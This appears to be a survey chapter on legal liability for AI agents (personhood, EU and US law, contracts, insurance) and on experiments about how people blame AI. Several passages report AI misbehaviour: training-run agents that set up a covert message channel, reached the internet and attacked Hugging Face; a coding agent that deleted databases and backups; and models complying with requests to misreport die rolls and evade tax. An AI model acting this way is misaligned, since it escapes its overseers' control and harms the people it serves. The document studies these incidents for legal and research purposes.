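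The capital required to compensate an AI agent's victims has been called a "digital peculium", after the fund that a Roman slave could manage and trade with. In Mukherjee and Chang's account of the Roman rules, a creditor sued the master, who owed the full amount if he had ordered the transaction, and otherwise only up to the value of the fund. The slave remained property throughout, so the precedent doesn't require personhood. A legislature could likewise require whoever deploys an agent to set money aside for its victims, while leaving that person liable for anything they had ordered.

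Copying is the hardest problem. A person who loses a licence can't easily get a new identity, but a banned agent can copy itself and get new credentials. Suppose each agent must post a $10,000 deposit, and an operator can make $50,000 by running one that breaks the rules. The operator loses the deposit, registers an identical copy and makes $40,000 each time. As in Carlton's taxi business, the owner loses only what each entity holds, but an agent costs much less to replace than a taxi.

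Leibo and colleagues discuss two remedies. The first gives each agent a permanent identity and records which agent created which, so that regulators could put a banned operator's new agents on probation. The second allows an agent to operate only inside a network of supervisors and organisations, all of whom lose standing if it misbehaves. The second seems more promising because it gives people with money and reputations a reason to watch the agent. But it works by making those people answer for the agent, which is close to the sponsorship that personhood was supposed to replace.

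Both remedies also depend on people registering their agents. Someone who hides behind anonymous companies to avoid liability is unlikely to register an agent honestly. Model providers could refuse to serve unregistered agents, but anyone can download an open-weight model for free and run it on their own machines. The paper, most of whose authors work at Google DeepMind, assumes that model providers are already properly accountable.

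### The case against

Chesterman accepts that a state could make an AI system a legal person, as India has done for temples and New Zealand for a river. He argues that none should do so now. Advocates of legal personhood compare AI systems with companies, but a company is a group of people, and its decisions can ultimately be traced to them. An AI system is made by people, and even they may not understand why it acted as it did.

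Chesterman also expects makers to use personhood to avoid liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Limited liability for companies already creates a similar temptation, although courts can sometimes hold the people behind a company liable if they used it for fraud. He would rather require developers to make their code traceable, supervise their systems strictly and prove that they can pay for harm.

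These measures work well when the developer or deployer can be found, but poorly for the agent whose owner is dead. Limited personhood does little better in that case unless the agent holds money, and even then a legislature could let courts freeze its account and shut down its servers, much as they arrest a ship, without making it a person. The remaining argument for personhood is a game-theoretic one, cited by Leibo and colleagues, that an AI system with property can be deterred by the threat of losing it. That would matter if AI systems came to weigh such losses in their decisions, but a court would first have to know that the system did so and that no copy of it would continue operating in its place.

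### What the law says now

Alexander and colleagues report that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the question treats AI systems as legal objects. Mukherjee and Chang note that Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 went further and banned AI personhood by statute. Utah lets a program renew prescriptions, but its law prohibits treating the program as a person who could answer for them.

In the best-known case on the subject, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that a passenger could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. This was in 2022. The airline's policy did not allow such claims, and it refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia described the airline as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable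 submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts, but Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) predicts that American judges will reach the same conclusion.

According to Dickinson Wright, an influential restatement of American agency law treats a computer program as its user's instrument, so a company can't claim that its software exceeded its authority, as it might claim about an employee. In the US, electronic contracts can bind a company even if no human reviewed them.

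California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault. In a negligence case, a company can therefore still make the argument at the centre of Matthias's responsibility gap, that no reasonable person could have predicted what a learning machine would do.

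The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data caused by a defect in its product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It can also be liable for a defect that appears later, through an update or the system's own learning, while the manufacturer still controls the product.

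The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Judges can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively hard to prove, they can also presume it when the claimant shows that it is likely. A rule like this would have helped the British subpostmasters, who had to contest Horizon's figures without access to the system. But the directive excludes purely financial losses, so it wouldn't have covered most of theirs, or Moffatt's.

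In 2022 the Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of these other cases. It would have made it easier to prove fault when an AI system caused harm, for instance to a job applicant whom a screening program had unlawfully rejected. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Europeans with such claims still depend mainly on national negligence rules and on laws against discrimination.

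### Agents that break into computers

Criminal law is harder to apply to AI agents than civil law because most hacking offences require intent. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports one researcher's account of an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026. In that account, agents in a training run found a way to use a software package manager as a message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised some of Hugging Face's systems.

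Nobody appears to have told the agents to do this. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws, and OpenAI is contesting the case. At the panel, Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said lawyers "aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company". Finding a defendant was easy in this case because OpenAI identified the agents as its own. By contrast, the owner of the OpenClaw agent that attacked a software volunteer is still unknown.

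In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the federal hacking statute. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly causes" damage by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not build in reasonable safeguards. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

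Despite the article's title, the bill would make companies and people liable, not the agents. The developer's duty is fairly clear because it resembles negligence. The operator's is less clear because, in MeriTalk's summary, it is the agent that acts recklessly. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk. If the bill uses the summary's wording, courts will have to decide whether software can do that, or ask whether the person who gave the agent its task and passwords was reckless.

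Other senators disagree about who should pay. Hawley and Dick Durbin have proposed classing AI systems as products so that injured people can sue their makers, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits* reports that a bill Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025 would instead protect developers who disclosed how their systems worked, and leave doctors, lawyers and other professionals liable for errors in work they did with AI. Disclosure would help a doctor choose a product but wouldn't let the doctor correct a particular wrong answer.

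### Contracts that pass the cost on

Laws like California's stop a company from blaming its AI when an injured person sues, but companies can still agree among themselves who will bear the cost. Suppliers usually write the contracts, and Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* finds that contracts for AI agents typically place the risk of bad output "firmly on the customer". English law reads a promise of reasonable care into such contracts, but a supplier can keep that promise by developing the agent properly, even if the agent then makes a costly mistake.

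Meta's terms for businesses, which took effect on 30 October 2026, make them "solely responsible" for the risks of Meta's AI features. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* (2026) gives the example of a shop whose AI agent misstates the refund policy on WhatsApp. A customer can hold the shop to what the agent wrote, much as Moffatt did with Air Canada. Under Meta's separate terms for business agents, the shop may also have to pay Meta's legal costs if the customer sues Meta. The shop can't negotiate these terms, and it can't see or change how the model works.

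OpenAI put a similar release in its ChatGPT Business Hub terms. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that lawyers thought the first version might restrict even unrelated claims, such as a publisher's copyright claim. OpenAI narrowed the terms on 18 November, but businesses still give up certain claims arising from their own AI agents.

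Suppliers can reasonably argue that some risks are outside their control. The customer decides what an agent may do, and a shop might let one issue unlimited refunds. Many suppliers also rent the underlying model from another company and can't promise how it will behave after an update. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Supply Risk* argues that such a supplier still chose the model and controls, among other things, how it protects data, what the agent has permission to do and what records it keeps. Suppliers that ran their services on another company's cloud once made the same excuse about outages, and eventually accepted a share of the responsibility.

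It would be sensible to divide the cost according to who could have prevented the mistake, and the American Medical Association uses that reasoning when it asks developers to accept liability for autonomous diagnosis. Meta's terms don't divide the cost this way. They also can't bind a stranger who never agreed to them, and the new EU directive forbids manufacturers from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person. But if the shop is too small to pay, a stranger may have to sue Meta, which can then demand the money back from the shop.

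### Insurers draw back

A business that accepts these terms may not know whether its own insurance will pay until it makes a claim, because most policies were written before AI agents existed and don't mention them. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is "silent" in this way, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

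Insurers are now preparing to exclude some of this risk. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

| Form | What it removes from a general liability policy |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation |
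| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the separate cover for products and completed work |

The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It applies to almost any use or development of AI, and even to a failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread to most kinds of business policy.

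It is too early to say that insurers have stopped covering harm from AI. Verisk did not know in July how many insurers were using its exclusion forms, and *The coverage gap* (aicentral) reports that AIG told a regulator it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions it had asked permission to use. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose them. Some cyber insurers are adding explicit cover for AI, though often with low limits. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. It also describes a coding agent that deleted a company's databases and backups in nine seconds in April 2026. The agent used valid credentials, so a policy that covers break-ins might not have paid.

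Insurers worry mainly about many claims arriving at once. Factory accidents were insurable because they happened separately and at a fairly steady rate. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year, or $10 million, and will almost never see more than 20. If all the businesses use the same model and one fault affects them all, the average is still $10 million a year, but it comes as a single $10 billion bill about once in a thousand years. An Aon executive said the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error.

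Dedicated AI insurance exists, but the amounts are small. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Those developers can pay for many accidents themselves, but a small deployer can't. If it has no insurance, the people it harms are in much the same position as the pedestrian hit by Carlton's taxi.

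Speakers at the October panel discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Each large reactor must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the reactor operators contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any further loss. This could suit the few companies that train the largest models, since regulators know who they are and they could afford the contributions. It would work less well for the many businesses that deploy AI agents, because a business can start running an agent without telling any regulator or insurer, while the United States has fewer than a hundred working reactors and each needs a federal licence.

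## Experiments and surveys: whom people blame and which machine decisions they accept

Courts treat AI systems as objects that can't be defendants, but jurors may still think an AI was partly at fault. They then have to assign its share of the blame to someone else, which can change how much a victim receives. Researchers have tested how people divide blame between humans and machines, how people behave when a machine can cheat for them, and which decisions they would let a machine make.

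### Where the AI's share of the fault goes

In November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied OpenClaw) reported an experiment in which 199 American adults with university degrees acted as jurors. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They first learned a simplified version of the test for negligence.

Each participant then judged two of four accidents, each of which caused a $100,000 loss. In one, a shop owner and a restaurant owner shared a web server. The restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix a slow website, and the system made space by deleting old records without asking. Most of the records belonged to the shop, whose owner had ignored two emails recommending backups.

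The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that developed and deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. Participants then divided the fault again among the other three.
3. Participants learned how the law turns fault into money, and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed what each party would owe.

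In the first phase, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. Participants assigned it some fault in 25% of all verdicts. That share was 37% in the case of the deleted records, but only 10% in a case where a man following an AI's diet plan damaged his kidneys by adding a fast that his friend had suggested. Participants who thought everyday AI tools had plans or feelings were barely more likely to blame the AI, so most of this blame probably doesn't come from mistaking software for a person.

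When jurors could no longer blame the AI, they often did not shift its whole share of the fault to the company. Of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) now assigned more fault to the victim, the user or both. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". Their count assumes that the company should absorb the AI's entire share. A juror could instead divide that share among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares, so that 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI becomes roughly 12%, 47% and 41%. By that standard, blame leaked in 27% of verdicts.

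The lower figure is the better measure of bias, because a juror who keeps the proportions of blame the same hasn't shown bias against anyone. The higher figure is closer to what victims and users would notice. Either figure could partly reflect jurors changing their minds, since no comparison group repeated the exercise with the AI still on the list.

### What a few points of fault cost

American states have different rules for victims who were partly at fault. Comparative negligence reduces a victim's compensation by their percentage of the fault. A common variant also gives nothing to a victim with 50% or more of the fault. Contributory negligence, which defeated many injured workers' claims in the nineteenth century, gives nothing to a victim with any fault. The table shows what a victim could recover from a $100,000 loss.

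| Victim's share of the fault | Comparative negligence | Same, with a 50% bar | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 5% | $95,000 | $95,000 | $0 |
| 45% | $55,000 | $55,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |

If a juror moves five points of the AI's fault to the victim, the victim loses $5,000 under the first rule. Under the second, the victim loses $55,000 if those five points raise their share of fault from 45% to 50%. Under the third, the victim loses the whole $100,000 if the juror had assigned them no fault before.

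Points that move to the user can hurt the victim too, because the user may have no money. Two participants in the experiment began with the division described above, 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. One then gave the AI's whole share to the company, while the other raised the shares of both the victim and the user. Under comparative negligence, their verdicts would have these results:

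| | First participant | Second participant |
|---|---|---|
| Final fault of victim, company and user | 10%, 55%, 35% | 25%, 30%, 45% |
| Victim recovers if everyone can pay | $90,000 | $75,000 |
| Victim recovers if the user has no money and the company owes only its own share | $55,000 | $30,000 |
| Victim recovers if the user has no money and the company must cover the user's share | $90,000 | $75,000 |

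The last row applies joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them. Nguyen and colleagues propose this rule for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. The rule would more than double the second victim's compensation if the user were penniless, but it could not recover the 15 points that moved to the victim. It could also make a small firm with 1% of the fault pay nearly the whole bill. Nguyen and colleagues accept this burden on small firms because the rule would push companies of every size to prevent harm and insure against it.

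The third phase tested whether jurors would invent a little fault to make a rich company pay, which would make the proposal work badly. Few participants changed their verdicts enough to matter. Among those who learned a rule with a threshold, 10 of 258 verdicts crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore the payment, and repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word.

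This is fairly reassuring about joint and several liability, because most of the relevant verdicts began with the company at 0% of the blame, where one more percentage point would have triggered the rule. It is much weaker evidence about contributory negligence, since only 14 of the 58 verdicts under that rule began with the victim at 1% to 20%. The researchers also did not tell participants who could afford to pay, while a real juror can guess that an AI company has more money than its customer.

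### The hacked bank and the unfair loans

Two other studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether people blame the machine or the human. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants stories in which someone hacks bank accounts for money. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could give both a high rating.

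| Story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells the AI to hack the accounts, and it does. | 47 | 87 |
| A user asks the AI to make money, and it chooses to hack. | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides by itself to seek money and to hack. | 73 | 49 |
| The AI tells a person to hack the accounts, and the person does. | 57 | 87 |
| The AI tells a person to make money, and the person chooses to hack. | 26 | 94 |

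People blamed the AI more than its user when the AI had chosen the crime. But an AI that followed an order to hack received a blame score of 47, compared with 87 for a person who did the same. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human is freer to refuse an order.

They also added a developer who had skipped security tests or ignored the results. This lowered the ratings of the user, especially when the user had only asked for money, but barely changed those of the AI.

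Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people held a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the human worked with an AI system. In four experiments, about 1,800 participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. They learned that an audit had found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but not which member had made it. The second member was a colleague for some participants and an AI system for others.

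When participants imagined being on the team, they assigned themselves 48 out of 100 points of responsibility if their partner was an AI and 41 if it was a colleague. When they judged a stranger whose team had falsified clients' finances, they gave the stranger about 65 points if the partner was an AI and 51 if it was human. Participants saw the AI as less free to make its own choices. In the experiment that measured this perception, it statistically accounted for a little under half of the difference.

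The results are compatible because the stories give people different information. Readers of the banking story know that the AI chose to commit a crime, while readers of the loan story don't know who did what, and many seem to assume that the human was in charge. The measurements also differ. Nyilasy and colleagues used a single slider to divide 100 points between the two team members, so someone who thinks software can't be responsible for anything has to give all the points to the human. They also compared a human with an AI partner to a human with a human partner, whereas Carro and Lagnado compared an AI with its own user.

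After a real accident, as in the loan story, often nobody knows what the software did until someone examines its records, which the company usually holds. People are therefore likely to blame the human operator at first, and may continue to if the records are never made public.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018; published in a journal in 2020) found that a machine can get less blame for a known mistake when a human also makes one. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. One driver controlled the car and a second could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

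A fully self-driving car and its maker together received 76 points of blame out of 100. They received 60 for the same mistake when a human supervisor had also failed to intervene. Uber's safety driver in Arizona was such a supervisor. The result suggests that a company can make itself look less blameworthy by putting a person in the driving seat, even if that person can do little to prevent a crash. But the effect disappeared in stories where the car had to hit either one person or five, and Nguyen and colleagues cite a later experiment in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones.

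### Cheating through a machine

Kentucky's judges became more lenient when part of the blame for their decisions could fall on a recommendation. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people also become less honest when a machine can cheat for them. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and were paid according to the reported results, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. In the first experiment, the researchers assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them, using one of three ways to instruct it.

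| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported each roll themselves. | 95% |
| They wrote a rule telling the machine what to report for each number. | about 75% |
| They chose honest, partly honest or dishonest examples to train the machine. | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which participants could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same rates among those who delegated. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort at seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine, without having to spell out the lie by writing "if the die shows 1, report 6". The dial might also have suggested that seeking profit was acceptable. Relabelling it to say how far the machine should prioritise profit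 made no real difference, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because the dial still presented profit as a legitimate goal.

How people gave instructions seems to affect cheating more than whether they gave them to a machine or a person. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked for more from an AI than from a human assistant.

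The human assistants complied with fully dishonest requests much less often than the AI model did. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, reports that 42% of human assistants and 93% of the AI model's responses complied in the die-roll task. In a similar game about tax evasion, the figures were 26% and 61%. Human assistants who refused gave up the chance to earn a bonus. Attaching an explicit ban on misreporting to each request reduced the AI's compliance most, while a general reminder about fairness reduced it less.

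The models were GPT-4 and others of its time, so those compliance rates may not describe current systems. The results about people are more likely to continue to apply, because they concern how comfortable people are giving vague instructions.

Together with the bank-hacking stories, these findings point to a bad incentive. People cheat most when they set only a goal, and observers blame a user who set only a goal much less than one who ordered the crime. The user in the banking story had asked for nothing improper. Observers would probably be harsher if they knew that a user had hoped for cheating, but a vague instruction leaves little evidence of that.

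### What makes a machine's decision acceptable

The most detailed evidence about what people want from a machine that judges them comes from hiring. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices each between two hiring systems. The researchers varied each system's features at random to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that applicants would choose a system.

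| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| The AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of the AI alone | 28.7 points |
| The system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 points |
| The AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass | 25.7 points |
| Rejected applicants can have a human review the decision | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
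| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 points |

A human decision-maker therefore mattered about as much as an improvement in accuracy that would save 20 of every 100 qualified applicants from wrongful rejection. People seem willing to give up a lot of accuracy for a human decision, but these figures are averages and don't show that any particular applicant would make that trade.

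Participants valued the right to a review, and they valued it almost equally at every error rate. This is surprising because a review helps more people when the system makes more mistakes. If reviewers corrected half of all wrongful rejections, they would reverse the wrongful rejection of 5 of every 100 qualified applicants at a 10% error rate and 15 at a 30% error rate, so a review should be worth about three times as much under the worse system. Wang and colleagues think that people may partly want a review for its own sake, perhaps because it treats them with respect. Participants may also not have done the arithmetic, since nobody told them how often reviews succeed. Either way, an employer can't assume that a more accurate system will make applicants stop wanting a way to challenge it.

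The experiment left open whether the human who "decides" would read the application or approve the AI's suggestion in two seconds. A human signature, like the doctor's name on a Utah prescription, could therefore make a decision acceptable without the human judgement that applicants wanted.

Accountability also matters to people judging AI in general, though less than some other concerns. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans rated samples from a list of 100 uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. Letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons received the lowest average rating, 1.3. Participants also said whether each use was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability.

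Together these five qualities predicted 91% of the variation in the average ratings, compared with 70% for risk and benefit alone. The 91% is probably inflated because people who dislike a use may tick every bad quality on the list. When Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to those who accepted a use and those who rejected it, the five qualities predicted 47%.

In their model, an organisation's use of AI is rated about one point lower if everyone, rather than nobody, thinks it reduces accountability. The drop is more than two points if everyone, rather than nobody, calls it dishonest or unnatural. For personal uses, accountability made almost no difference. A company that accepts or insures liability for its AI may therefore answer the objection about accountability but not stronger ones, such as the view that a machine shouldn't make the decision at all.

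### Courts, clinics and public offices

People may accept a machine in place of a judge if the dispute is small. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2025 study in which 488 Germans, matched to the population by age, gender and education, read about a dispute between a tenant and a landlord. Both sides first took legal advice from an AI. When that failed to settle the dispute, another AI proposed a solution in court without a human judge.

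Participants rated their agreement that the benefits outweighed the risks on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 3.29 for the advice and 3.28 for the settlement. Removing the judge barely changed the average, although many participants worried about not having one. For the settlement, the most common concern was that the AI would make mistakes, followed by the lack of a human element. The main attractions were saving time and money. Some participants would accept the AI only if a lawyer checked its work or a judge kept the final decision, while others thought it would be more neutral than a judge.

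People who believed AI was fair were more favourable, but trust in the German legal system had no detectable effect. This counts against the idea that people turn to machines mainly because they have lost faith in courts.

National surveys in Germany and the Netherlands, which Kieslich and colleagues cite, found that people considered AI in the legal system especially risky and gave it little approval. AI is probably easier to accept in a rent dispute because less is at stake and because the story did not make clear whether the AI's solution was binding. Someone could reasonably accept AI in that role and still object to it sending people to prison.

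Research in other fields shows a similar pattern. Studies cited by Eriksson and colleagues found that people accept AI in healthcare more readily for administration and assistance than for diagnosing and treating patients on its own. In public services, people would rather see it used to help unemployed people find work or to settle refugees than to decide on parole. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey cited by Wang and colleagues, most Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions.

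### From answers to behaviour

Like the studies of mock jurors and doctors, most of these experiments ask people to read a few paragraphs and judge them on their own, whereas the jury in the Tesla case heard weeks of evidence and reached a verdict together. Almost all participants came from the United States, Britain, Germany and other Western countries, and most were recruited through online panels. People elsewhere may expect different things of courts, companies and officials, so these results are a poor basis for predicting what they would accept.

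People's statements about responsibility may not predict their behaviour. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study in which people generally accepted responsibility for a self-driving car, but their sense of control had no significant effect on whether they intended to take the wheel in an emergency. The die-roll experiments measured behaviour, though with at most 60 cents at stake.

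Acceptance may also change with use. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with experience of a particular use of AI generally considered it more acceptable. Experience may reassure people, or those who already approve may be more likely to try it. The pattern also held for organisations' uses of AI, which people often can't avoid, so self-selection probably isn't the whole explanation. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to survey the same patients or job applicants before and after a hospital or employer introduced a system, including those who were turned away.
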